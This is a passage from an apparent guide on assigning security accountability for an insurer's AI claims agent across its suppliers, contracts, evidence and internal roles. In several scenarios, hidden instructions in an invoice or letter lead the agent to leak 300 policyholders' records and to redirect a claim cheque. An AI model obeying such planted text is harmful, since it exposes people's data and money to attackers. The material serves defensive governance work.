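| Test the whole agent before launch | Insurer | Insurer's testers, with the contractor | Insurer | Insurer |
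| Decide how long to keep logs | Insurer | Risk staff | Insurer | Insurer |
| Limit what each tool can do | Contractor | Contractor | Vendor | Contractor |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Contractor | Contractor | Vendor | Contractor |
| Record every tool call | Contractor | Contractor, through the cloud company's agent service | Vendor | Contractor |
| Patch the operating system and the software that runs the agent | Cloud company | Cloud company | Vendor | Insurer |
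| Keep the platform's customers apart | Cloud company | Cloud company | Vendor | Cloud company |
| Test the main model and document its weaknesses | Model company | Model company | Model company | Insurer |
| Run and protect the main model | Model company | Model company | Model company | Insurer |

Most of these assignments follow CoSAI, but some need explaining.

The duty to limit permissions is now split into two activities. The database team decides which records the agent's account may open. The contractor decides which functions the tools offer and makes the look-up tool check that each record belongs to the person asking. Either restriction can fail independently, so each needs its own owner.

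CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering and moderation" but leaves the work to the deployer. That may suit an abusive-language filter, which is much the same for every customer, but it does not suit filtering invoices, because the model provider receives only text and cannot know that some of it was invisible on the original page. Elsewhere CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for checking inputs, and the table uses that assignment.

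Only the deployer can set sensible business limits. CoSAI recounts how a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The model's developer could not have known the dealer's lowest price.

Logging also divides into recording events and retaining the records. The contractor has to make the agent record each tool call and its details, each human override, and each attempt to cross a boundary. The insurer has to decide how long to keep those records, and the cloud company must provide settings that let the insurer control this.

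### What moves when the operating model changes

Subscribing to a finished application moves five of the twelve activities to the vendor, but the insurer keeps all the activities it had. It has fewer suppliers to supervise, since one vendor replaces the contractor and the cloud company. However, it can no longer read the agent's instructions or inspect its filters, so its testers have to judge the product from outside.

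If the insurer hosts an open model, it takes on three more activities, for a total of eight. It then controls when the model changes, and claimants' text no longer goes to a model company. But the extra work requires specialists that a claims business may not employ.

CoSAI is inconsistent about who is responsible for the safety of open models. Its description of IaaS makes the customer responsible for the model's safety, but its table of prompts makes the model provider responsible for the model's built-in safety instructions under every operating model. The publisher of an open model usually has no contract with the insurer and cannot stop the contractor from weakening those protections by further training. Although the publisher can be responsible for the protections it released, the insurer has to make sure they still work.

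### One injection through every layer

Suppose a garage emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction for the agent to add the names, addresses and claim details of recent claimants to its reply. The agent's database account can open every claim, and nobody reads the reply before it is sent. The garage receives the details of 300 policyholders.

CoSAI works through a similar attack on a customer chatbot. Applied to the insurer, its reasoning runs as follows:

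- In the business and usage layer, the insurer answers for letting the agent reply to strangers without review, and for having a plan for such an incident.
- In the information layer, the insurer answers for how it classified the claims records and for letting the agent reach all of them.
- In the application layer, the contractor answers for a filter that passed on text no human reader could see, and for a look-up tool that never checked whose records it was fetching.
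- In the platform layer, the cloud company answers for the separation between its customers. The separation worked, and no other company's data leaked.
- In the model layer, the model company answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting that weakness.

CoSAI says the purpose of the exercise is to ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" This is more useful than looking for one culprit, because several controls failed and each needs its own fix.

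The insurer should restrict the database account first, even though the model's error was the most conspicuous. A restricted account would have limited the leak to one claim, whereas a better-trained model would only make the attack less likely to succeed.

Responsibility for the access failure depends on what the insurer and the contractor had agreed. CoSAI makes the deployer accountable for defining which data the chatbot may reach, and the developer accountable for the controls that enforce the definition. If the insurer had asked only for "access to claims data" and got it, the insurer was responsible because its definition was too broad. If it had asked for access to one claim at a time and the contractor's tool ignored that restriction, the contractor was responsible. Without a written definition, each could plausibly blame the other.

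CoSAI also has a table showing who is accountable for each kind of text in a prompt. The version below combines the rows for planning, tool-calling and multi-step instructions because their entries are the same.

| Text in the prompt | Self-run (IaaS) | Managed platform (PaaS) | Finished application (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question or data | Customer | Customer | Application developer's customer |
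| The standing instructions, or system prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Documents the system retrieves | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Instructions for planning and using tools | Customer | Agentic platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Only one entry is "shared", and it matters most to the insurer. If the agent retrieves the garage's invoice from a mailbox on a managed platform, no single party is responsible for what the invoice contains.

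The insurer can fix this by dividing the entry into three activities, each with its own owner, so that nobody has to vouch for the garage. The head of claims is responsible for the decision to accept documents from strangers. The database team is responsible for storing them apart from the insurer's own records. The contractor is responsible for extracting the text, removing anything a human reader could not see, and marking the rest as untrusted.

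### Whether the framework keeps its own rule

The shared entry for retrieved documents is one of several lapses in CoSAI's division of responsibility. CoSAI's main matrix combines the five layers with the four operating models, which gives 20 cells for the customer and 20 for the provider. It marks 11 of the customer's cells "shared" and another seven "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider. But all 20 of the provider's cells are "provider-managed", defined as the provider owning and operating the controls, so in seven places the matrix puts both sides in full charge of the same layer.

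The detailed component tables assign accountability much better. Each of their 17 rows, from user training to computing infrastructure, has exactly one accountable party.

The difference is mainly one of scale, because a layer contains many activities. With a finished application, for example, the matrix marks the information layer as "shared". In CoSAI's longer description of that layer, the customer classifies the data and sets privacy policies, while the provider encrypts the data and filters content. The platform layer in the IaaS column can be divided in the same way. The customer looks after the operating system, the model's protections and the monitoring, and the provider looks after computing power, storage and networks. For the matrix, then, listing the activities separately does remove the conflict. When the insurer finds the word "shared" in a supplier's table, it should ask for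 a more detailed one that lists each activity and its owner.

Each new division creates another point at which one party must hand something to another, so the insurer should stop dividing an activity once a single party can carry it out and show that it has done so.

Autonomy makes duties harder to divide. CoSAI grades agents' autonomy from L0 to L5, on a scale adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, and accountability for an agent's behaviour shifts as the level rises.

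| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | Example at the insurer | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carry out every action | Give information | Answers a question about policy terms | User or deployer |
| L1 | Start each action | Take single steps | Fetches a claim when a clerk asks | User or deployer |
| L2 | Approve each plan | Act after approval | Prepares a payment for a clerk to approve | Application developer |
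| L3 | Watch it work | Act within guardrails | Pays small claims while a clerk watches | Application developer |
| L4 | Deal with exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Pays claims of up to £500 unwatched | Application developer and agentic platform provider |
| L5 | Review afterwards | Decide across domains | Settles claims and changes policies across departments | Application developer and agentic platform provider |

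An agent can be at L0 for one task and L4 for another, so the insurer should grade each task separately. CoSAI advises deployers to document the level of any agent at L3 or above and review it every quarter.

At L2, the contractor becomes accountable for the agent's behaviour even though a clerk approves each payment. The duties can be divided here because the contractor can take responsibility for making the approval screen show the true payee and amount, and the insurer can take responsibility for the clerk's decision.

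At L4, CoSAI gives the contractor and the cloud company shared accountability, which breaks its own rule. Part of this accountability can also be divided. The insurer is accountable for choosing the agent's boundaries, as CoSAI says it must be at this level too, the contractor for configuring them, and the cloud company for enforcing them. But suppose the agent pays £400 on a forged invoice that would have fooled most clerks. The payment was under the limit, every boundary held, and each party did its job. Dividing the duties further would not show who is accountable for the payment, because "behaviour" results from all the activities together.

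The shift also creates a poor incentive, because the insurer can pass more accountability to its suppliers by giving the agent more freedom. Its customers are unlikely to accept that, and neither did the Canadian tribunal that ruled against Air Canada. The sensible fix is to make one party accountable for the result and assign responsibility for the activities separately. The insurer then answers to its policyholders for every payment, however autonomous the agent is, and its suppliers answer to the insurer for their parts of the work.

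### The AI Controls Matrix

CoSAI's tables name the owner of an activity but often don't specify what the owner should do. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists security controls in 18 domains, from auditing to managing staff devices, and explains how each role should carry them out. The roles include cloud providers, model providers, application providers and "AI customers", meaning organisations that use AI services. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) contains the guidance for this last role.

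Under the control on independent assessments, for example, every provider must have a qualified outsider assess it at least once a year, with adversarial testing where applicable. The customer must obtain the provider's report, look for gaps that matter to its own use, and raise them with the provider, but it does not have to commission its own assessment. Under the control on remediation, the provider then fixes what the assessor found, and the customer tracks the critical findings and verifies that the fixes work for its own system.

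That second duty is easy to neglect. Suppose an assessor finds that the cloud company's agent service kept permissions active for an hour after a customer withdrew them. The company might reduce the delay to five minutes and close the finding. That could be enough for a customer whose agent summarises meetings, but the insurer's agent might make dozens of payments in five minutes, so the insurer would need to ask for a stronger fix.

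The matrix gives several roles instructions for the same control without always specifying which of them is accountable for the result, a weakness that CoSAI's rule would correct. For example, it requires all actors to establish a security baseline for application security, and its customer guidance for the first auditing control repeats almost all of the general instructions for providers. The Cloud Security Alliance partly addresses this by telling customers to document who audits what across the supply chain and to define where the provider's controls end and their own begin. An insurer could use CoSAI's method to do this, then use the matrix to check that each named owner has a complete list of tasks.

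Neither scheme gives a general reason for assigning a duty to one owner rather than another. This becomes a problem when a supplier disputes its entry in the table.

### What 272 experts thought

Expert opinion may supply such a reason. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about; 106 rated privacy, and 103 rated the security weaknesses of AI systems.

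For each of 24 risks, participants rated seven kinds of actor from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists three components of responsibility: how far an actor ought to take the lead, whether it had the skills and resources to address the risk, and how far it caused or contributed to the harm.

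Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI decisions mostly received 2 or 3, and deployers were generally in between. The experts rated each actor separately and could give two actors the top score, so the study cannot identify a single accountable party, even where they agree.

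In written comments on security and privacy, one expert rejected the panel's prevailing view that model developers are primarily responsible for security weaknesses. This expert thought the weaknesses belonged to the whole system and that whoever deploys the model must manage them, because "no system is expected to secure itself". Another argued that protection has to come from outside the model, which also supports giving the duty to those who build and run the application.

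On privacy, the expert who put the deployer first listed what it controls, such as how long to keep prompts, which personal details to remove, who may log in and which documents the system can search. Another participant wanted to move responsibility from users to regulators, because people accept terms and conditions without reading them and often have no alternative service.

The study describes disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that it depends on values more than facts, so more data would not settle these disputes. It also used one overall rating, which did not separate who can act from who should. A model company might score highly because it has the best researchers, and an insurer because it controls the claims database, and both scores could be right.

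The results also need careful handling because participants were judging risks to society as a whole, and the party best placed to reduce injection worldwide may not be the best one to filter a single insurer's incoming mail. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though it had no influence on the analysis. The study placed the main burden on developers, and a bank is more likely to deploy AI than to develop it.

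Still, the study supports CoSAI's rule in one respect, because it warns of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many actors ends up with none of them.

### Risks that belong to no single part

The most serious objection to this method is that its first step, listing components, assumes that every risk is in one of them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London that Microsoft helped to fund. They give three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about a risk in its own AI system. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, or may have created it without noticing. The risk may also arise only from the way several suppliers' parts interact, in which case it does not appear until the firm starts using the system.

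The insurer's agent could easily contain a risk of the third kind. The agent can correct a policyholder's address, and it can pay claims of up to £500, some of them by cheque to the address on file. An attacker sends a letter with hidden text that gets the agent to change the address of someone with an open claim. Two days later the agent approves the real claim, which is under the limit, and posts the cheque to the attacker. The address tool works as the contractor designed it, and the database team granted exactly the permissions the two tools needed. The model company had documented the risk of injection, so a reviewer who examined each component separately could pass them all.

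Reed and colleagues argue that when harm arises from several choices that were each reasonable, no party is fully morally responsible, and placing the whole burden on one of them is incoherent. They propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider what the suppliers did.

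The table applies these criteria to the redirected cheque.

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Capacity to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Its model obeyed the hidden text | Knows the weakness but not the tools | The model's training | Can make success less likely |
| Cloud company | Its service carried out both actions | Sees the actions but not their purpose | The agent service | Can offer a way to delay actions |
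| Contractor | Connected both tools to one agent | Knows in which order the agent can use them | The tools' code | Can build a delay between them |
| Database team | Let the agent edit addresses | Knows that payments use the same address field | Database permissions | Can withdraw the permission to edit |
| Head of claims | Asked for both functions | Knows how claims fraud works | Approval rules | Can require a delay or a phone call |

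All five contributed, but none had all the knowledge. The last two columns matter more. A rule that holds payments for a week after an address change, or requires a call to the policyholder's old phone number, would stop this fraud even if the injection succeeded. The head of claims can order such a rule and judge how much inconvenience it is worth, and the contractor can build it. The insurer is therefore accountable for the rule, and the contractor is responsible for building it.

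The insurer can also add the search for harmful combinations to the list as a thirteenth activity, with itself as the accountable party. The contractor, the database team and the head of claims would go through the agent's tools in pairs and sequences, asking what an attacker could do with each combination. They would repeat the exercise whenever anyone added a tool, widened a permission or changed the model. This takes an afternoon with three tools, but thirty tools form 435 pairs, even before counting longer sequences, which is a good reason to give an agent few tools.

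So the rule of one accountable party can still hold despite the objection, but its meaning changes. The insurer is accountable for the combination because it is the only party that can bring the others' knowledge together and decide what the agent may do, not because it alone caused the risk.

Reed and colleagues do not say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict, as they often will. For injection, for example, the model company has the most knowledge and the insurer has the most control over the damage. It makes sense to consider control and preventive capacity first, because a party that cannot change anything can only take the blame. Contribution matters more afterwards, when the parties decide who pays for the harm. Knowledge should then determine who has to warn whom.

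Basing accountability on what each party actually knew can also backfire. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its systems closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The contractor would therefore have a reason not to test, and the insurer a reason not to read its logs. It is fairer to judge each party by what it could have found out with reasonable effort.

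None of these allocations protects the insurer from its regulators. Under EU data protection law, according to Reed and colleagues, a firm that decides to use an autonomous system is responsible for what the system does with personal data. They describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected the argument. The insurer likewise could not excuse a leak by showing that its contractor was accountable for the filter. The allocation would only help it get the filter repaired and perhaps recover some of the cost.

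Reed and colleagues also conclude that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that firms must set technical limits on what the agent can do. These limits are the best protection against combinations that the review misses. An agent that cannot edit addresses cannot redirect a cheque in this way, whichever supplier's part an attacker exploits.

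## Contracts and evidence between the parties

The insurer's table names one accountable party for each of thirteen activities, but it binds a supplier only if it is part of a contract. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves them to regulation, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to specify consequences and remedies in the contract at each boundary between layers.

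A contract generally binds only those who sign it. The insurer has one with its contractor, and the contractor has others with the model company and the cloud company. If the model company neglects its tests, the insurer can usually complain only to the contractor. Bryter's *Addendum Claude*, a supplement to the software vendor's customer contracts, describes a similar chain. It adds Anthropic to the list of companies that process customers' data, and Bryter gets Anthropic's models through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service. The customer depends on Bryter, Anthropic and Microsoft, but has this agreement only with Bryter.

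### Clauses to negotiate

Six subjects deserve a clause of their own in the insurer's contract with its contractor:

- Security duties should follow the components. If the contract covers only "the agent", the contractor can argue that the small post-sorting model is outside it. Attaching the table, with a separate row for that model, prevents the argument.
- Notice of model changes should arrive early enough for a test. A new version can make the agent less resistant to injection, or undo filters that the contractor tuned to the old one. Changes to the agent's instructions and tools need notice too.
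- Incident notice needs a limit in hours, counted from the first suspicion. A company that waits for proof may take weeks.
- Audit and testing rights should include permission to attack the system. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI forbade customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception in that clause for security tests. A contractor that tests an agent in this way should first get the model company's written consent.
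- Access to logs is worth little without a retention period and a delivery deadline.
- Liability caps limit what a party pays after breaking the contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when an outsider sues it. The insurer needs to know which way each indemnity runs.

### What two model companies offer

The contractor can promise the insurer only as much as its own suppliers allow. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's terms show what a customer gets without negotiating. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) shows what OpenAI demands when it is the buyer.

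The table marks entries from OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement because a new version has replaced it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the replacement to 1 January 2026.

| Point | Anthropic to its customers | OpenAI to its customers | OpenAI's demands on its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | None in the main terms; a separate addendum covers personal data | Personal-data breaches, "without undue delay" | Actual or suspected incidents, within 48 hours |
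| Notice of changes | 30 days for most new terms; nothing on model changes in the main terms | If an update "materially reduces" functionality (2025 agreement) | In advance, for any material change that could affect security |
| Audit | Audit reports through a compliance website | One audit a year at the customer's expense, or a summary of audit reports where the law permits | Review of records and facilities until a year after the contract ends |
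| Logs | No right in the main terms | Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may have access to usage logs | Audit logs on request |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months (2025 agreement) | Set in each contract |
| Cover for losses | Outsiders' intellectual property claims | Outsiders' intellectual property claims | Legally required costs of an incident that the supplier's breach caused, up to the contract's cap |

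OpenAI's commitment to report incidents, set out in its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), covers only breaches of the personal data that it or its subcontractors process. If its researchers discovered a new way to hijack agents that nobody had yet used on customers' data, the addendum would not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone.

OpenAI asks more of its suppliers than it promises its customers. This is partly justified, because a company with many customers cannot let each of them inspect its facilities, and one audit report can serve them all. The same reasoning does not justify weaker terms for customers on incident notice, because emailing thousands of customers within 48 hours takes about as much work as emailing one.

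Both companies hold the customer responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for the actions and transactions of OpenAI's own agents, and for oversight that suits the possible consequences. ConductAtlas dates that clause to 30 September 2026. The insurer would have been responsible for its agent's payments anyway, but it should not expect the model company to share the cost.

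### What the insurer could recover

Suppose the contractor pays the model company £3,000 a month on Anthropic's terms. The cap would be £36,000, well short of the £100,000 that 200 false claims could cost. The contractor would be unlikely to recover even £36,000. As the customer, it would have to bring the claim and show that the model company had broken a term, which is difficult because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and every model is known to be vulnerable to injection. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that OpenAI still excluded indirect damages in August 2026.

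OpenAI's 2025 agreement was slightly more generous. If OpenAI broke its security commitments, the customer could also claim indirect losses, still up to the 12-month cap. But those commitments concerned OpenAI's own systems. A November 2024 version lists measures such as encrypting stored data and recording requests for access to it. A hidden instruction in a garage's invoice would probably not put OpenAI in breach of any of them.

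The indemnities that matter most for security protect the model company. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against outsiders' claims related to the data those customers submit, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach or unlawful conduct caused the claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to cover claims related to the applications they built. If policyholders sued the model company over leaked claims records, the contractor might have to pay for the model company's defence.

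Anthropic may also suspend a customer's access, without liability, if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack. The insurer could lose its agent during an incident, so it needs enough clerks to process urgent claims by hand.

The contractor is a more realistic source of compensation. The insurer can ask the contractor to cover losses caused by its own failures, such as a look-up tool that fetches records without checking whose they are. A small contractor may be unable to pay, so the insurer should also require it to carry insurance and ask to see the policy.

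### Evidence and what each item proves

Money is hard to recover afterwards, so the insurer should check beforehand whether each party does its work. CoSAI wants verifiable evidence for every assignment and sorts it into five categories: governance, technical, operational, assessment and attestation. For example, a policy document is governance evidence, and an outside auditor's certificate is attestation.

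| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, a short document about a model | The intended uses, test results and known limits of one version | How the model behaves with the insurer's tools and data |
| Red-team report, from authorised attacks on a system | Which attacks the testers tried and how often they worked | Attacks that nobody tried, and later versions |
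| Bill of materials, a list of a product's components | Whether the product contains a part with a known flaw | Whether the contractor configured the parts safely |
| Penetration-test summary | That testers looked for ordinary security flaws within a stated scope | Anything outside the scope, and often the details |
| SOC 2 Type II report | That an auditor found certain controls working over a period of months | Whether the customer's application uses those controls |
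| ISO 27001 certificate | That a company manages information security systematically | Whether any particular product is secure |
| Override test result | That the stop button worked on a given day | Whether the night shift knows when to press it |

A certificate for a platform is little evidence that an application running on it is secure. The cloud company's SOC 2 report might correctly confirm that it kept its customers isolated from one another all year, even though the insurer's agent emailed policyholders' details to a garage during that year. The insurer should still check which services and dates the report covers, which exceptions the auditor found, and which controls the auditor assumed customers would run themselves. The insurer's table needs to name an owner for each of these customer-run controls.

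CoSAI lists minimum evidence for four kinds of vendor: model companies, cloud platforms, agent platforms and sellers of finished applications. It omits contractors that build custom applications, although their work often determines how much harm an injection can do. For these contractors, the insurer can use CoSAI's separate list for the application layer, which includes architecture documents, safety tests, override test results and records of the agent's actions.

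The more autonomy an agent has, the more evidence there should be. For an agent that acts only after approval or under supervision, CoSAI requires override tests every quarter. An agent that pays claims without supervision needs an override test every month or after each deployment, along with regular reviews of its permissions and full logs of its actions. An old red-team report can't replace a new one after the model changes, so each piece of evidence should state the version it describes.

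### Better documents and outside reviewers

In practice, much of the evidence on this list is missing or lacks detail. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites an analysis of public model cards that found fewer than half of the models had one, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. The usual template has nine sections, none of them about security.

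Appel proposes a tenth section with five parts: how attractive and exposed the model is to attackers, where its data came from, which protections the developers applied, how they limit attempts to copy the model or extract its data, and what security tests found. Appel also adds four questions to datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets: whether the data's purpose attracts attackers, what its makers did to protect it from attacks, whether anyone has attacked it successfully, and whether it will receive security updates.

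The part on security tests would be the most useful to the insurer, because suppliers would have to explain leaving it blank, whereas sharing test results is now a favour. Appel recognises that attackers can read public model cards too. Suppliers could avoid this by giving the security section only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, as OpenAI's suppliers may do with penetration-test summaries. Getting people to fill in the section at all is harder, since they already leave much of the existing template blank. Appel had not tested the idea, but suggests attacking systems documented with and without the new section and comparing the success rates.

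Documents that a supplier writes about itself also need checking. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype method for outside reviewers. The reviewers identify who holds each role, from leaders to affected communities, and interview them about each stage of the system's life. They also collect data, code and documents. They then grade both the process behind the system and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and write a report with recommendations.

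The researchers tried it on a large company's tool for tagging documents, where they interviewed four employees, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people. They found that the tagging tool was built because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI. Its builders had not properly consulted the intended users, and it never went into service. One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people downstream, but had no way to find out.

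These are real problems, but none is a security flaw. The researchers also applied the process themselves, and they tested only the half that relies on interviews because they did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system. Six outside experts mostly found the process sound and easy to learn. Three of them suggested changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as adding a role for "integrators". The insurer uses someone else's model, so it would need those changes before it could use the process.

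The experts were less hopeful about demand for outside reviews. One could not "fathom" any past employer submitting to one, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the incentives do not yet exist. This finding runs against the commercial interest of the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services and sponsored the university centre that helped fund the study. A buyer could create an incentive by making a review a condition of the contract, if the supplier wants the contract enough to agree.

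### When the supplier will not negotiate

Bargaining power varies along the insurer's supply chain. The insurer may be the contractor's biggest customer, so it can insist on most of the clauses above. The contractor is probably a minor customer of the model company, so it accepts the standard terms. If the insurer pushes too hard, the contractor may promise things it cannot deliver, such as a month's notice of model changes that the model company never announces.

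Standard terms can also pass down the chain. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the customer to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic can change those terms on 30 days' notice, so the vendor's customers agree in advance to changes they have no part in negotiating. Parties further down the chain can also have less time to object. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* gives a customer 15 days to object to a new subcontractor that will process its data, and treats silence as consent. If the contractor takes two weeks to pass the notice on, the insurer has one day left.

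Model clauses are the easiest remedy, though they have no effect if the supplier refuses to sign them. The insurer's lawyers could adapt OpenAI's public list of demands, including the 48-hour notice and the right to logs, for the contract with the contractor. A contractor that sells to large technology companies may already have accepted similar terms.

Recognised certificates suit large suppliers better, because one audit satisfies thousands of customers. Anthropic provides SOC 2 Type II reports through its compliance website. A small buyer gets the same report as a large one but can't ask the auditor to examine its own application.

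Customers that buy as a group can get a different contract. For example, Anthropic has a version of its commercial terms for US agencies that order through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body. A separate version does not necessarily contain stronger security promises, and few groups of insurers could match the US government's spending. An insurers' association might do better by asking for one specific commitment, such as advance notice of model changes.

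The insurer can also withhold permissions from the agent without anyone else's agreement. If the contractor has not shown that the stop button works, the agent prepares payments and a clerk approves them. If the model company gives no notice of changes, the contractor can run a set of test attacks every day and suspend the agent's payments when the results get worse. The agent then saves less work, but withholding permissions should still be the insurer's first choice for any serious risk, because it prevents the loss, whereas a liability clause pays out afterwards, if at all. It also adds the consequence that CoSAI's framework lacks, because a contractor that wants its agent to do more must first produce the evidence.

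### A notice clause for the insurer

The following clause is an illustration for the contract between the insurer and its contractor, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

1. The contractor tells the insurer's security contact and head of claims at least 240 hours before it changes the model version or the agent's instructions, filters or tools.
2. If the model company changes or withdraws the model with less notice, the contractor tells them within 24 hours of learning of it.
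3. After any change, a clerk approves every payment until the insurer has tested the agent and accepted the results in writing.
4. Each party tells the other within 24 hours of first suspecting that an attack has succeeded, or that a newly discovered attack would succeed. If the agent may still be paying money or disclosing records, the party telephones within one hour, and either party may stop the agent.
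5. The contractor forwards every security notice from the model company or the cloud company within 24 hours of receiving it.
6. When either party reports an attack, the contractor preserves the agent's logs and delivers them to the insurer within 48 hours.
7. If the contractor misses a deadline, the agent loses its permission to pay until the insurer restores it, and the contractor bears the cost of handling those claims by hand.

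The deadlines are short because delays add up. If the cloud company took 48 hours to tell the contractor, and the contractor took another 48 to tell the insurer, policyholders would go four days without a warning. Under British and EU data protection law, the insurer generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator once it knows of a reportable breach, and it will need most of that time to work out whose records the agent disclosed.

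The model company does not sign these terms, so paragraph 2 requires the contractor to report only what it has learned. A hosted model might still change without the contractor noticing. The contractor should therefore request a fixed model version if the model company offers one, and otherwise keep running the daily test attacks.

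## Naming owners inside the deploying organisation

The insurer is accountable for six of the thirteen activities in its table. The table shows which company is accountable for each activity, but a clerk who sees the agent paying the wrong people also needs to know whom to call. CoSAI's tables don't assign roles within the deploying organisation, because they put it and its users in a single column, so the insurer has to choose the people itself. It can make the security team the owner of AI security, let the business owner accept the risk under rules that the security team sets, or leave the decisions to a committee.

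### Security team, business owner or committee

Security staff know the attacks, and one team can apply the same rules to every agent in the company. Its head, the chief information security officer (CISO), usually also leads the response to incidents. But the CISO can't really own the security of AI deployments without the power to refuse a launch or switch off a system that another department depends on. Erwin (2026), the CISO of the internet company Fastly, argues in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* that responsibility and authority must match across the teams that manage a risk. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could otherwise take the blame for AI incidents they cannot prevent. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, quotes a security professional who said the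 role was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore".

A CISO with full authority will usually find it safer to refuse a request, because the CISO answers for breaches but not for claims that wait in a queue. Security teams also make mistakes. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, Vintz, whose company sells security software, describes an agent that let thousands of employees retrieve financial models and internal communications because the security team had misconfigured it. An error like this can easily go unnoticed when the same team sets the permissions and checks them.

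The business owner is better placed to weigh the risk against the benefit. The head of claims knows what fraud looks like and how much a delay costs, and the claims department's budget can bear the losses. Security still writes the rules, such as a ban on agents that choose their own payee. This arrangement fails when the head of claims signs off without understanding what a prompt injection can do, or has targets that reward only speed. It also fails when the head of claims accepts a risk that falls on other people, such as a leak of claimants' medical reports.

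Business owners also need a risk appetite, which is a statement of what kinds of loss the organisation will tolerate and how much. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, one of the security research company's advisers, who calls a missing risk appetite the "single most common governance gap we see". Without one, two department heads could accept very different risks with the same customers' data.

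A committee of legal, data, security and business staff can combine knowledge that no department has alone, as the case of the redirected cheque required. Deloitte considers it increasingly unrealistic for a single function to own technology risk from end to end. Only 11% of the technology leaders in its survey counted legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to their objectives, so a committee may be the only way to involve those staff.

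A group that shares responsibility for AI risk may fail to reach decisions, because any member can object and none has to answer for the delay. CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* observes that in many companies everyone owns AI risk, "which means no one". According to BCG's *Cybersecurity at AI Speed Requires Synchronization*, work that is urgent for one team loses priority when it passes to another, which often leads to late launches, breaches or near misses. Crowe's *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* recommends naming an accountable party for each category of risk and assigning responsibility for the hand-off whenever a risk passes between teams. Deloitte, BCG and Crowe all sell advice on reorganising companies, but Crowe's recommendation is close to CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity.

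The insurer can use parts of all three arrangements, as long as each decision has one owner. The head of claims decides what the agent may do, within rules written by the security team, which can also stop any agent. A committee sets the risk appetite and hears disputes, and its chair, an executive, must settle each one by a fixed date. The case for this arrangement rests on reasoning rather than data on losses, because surveys of ownership mostly measure opinions.

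### Slow approval and shadow AI

Any of these arrangements will fail if approval takes so long that staff stop asking for it. The result is shadow AI, the use at work of AI tools that the organisation has not approved or does not know about. If claims handlers have to wait ten weeks for permission to summarise repair reports with an AI tool, some will paste the reports into a public chatbot in the meantime. Policyholders' data will then leave the company on terms that nobody at the insurer has read.

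Michael Isensee, a partner at the consultancy KPMG, says that when colleagues see the CISO as an obstacle, projects go ahead "in the shadows", without the CISO. In Bromiley's report, Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, a security training company, similarly says that blanket bans push AI use to where it is harder to manage. Both are practitioners' judgements, given without data on how many people a slow process drives away.

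Employees often use AI in ways that no policy covers. In a 2026 ISACA poll, 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, but only 38% reported having a formal, comprehensive AI policy. In Bromiley's survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy at all.

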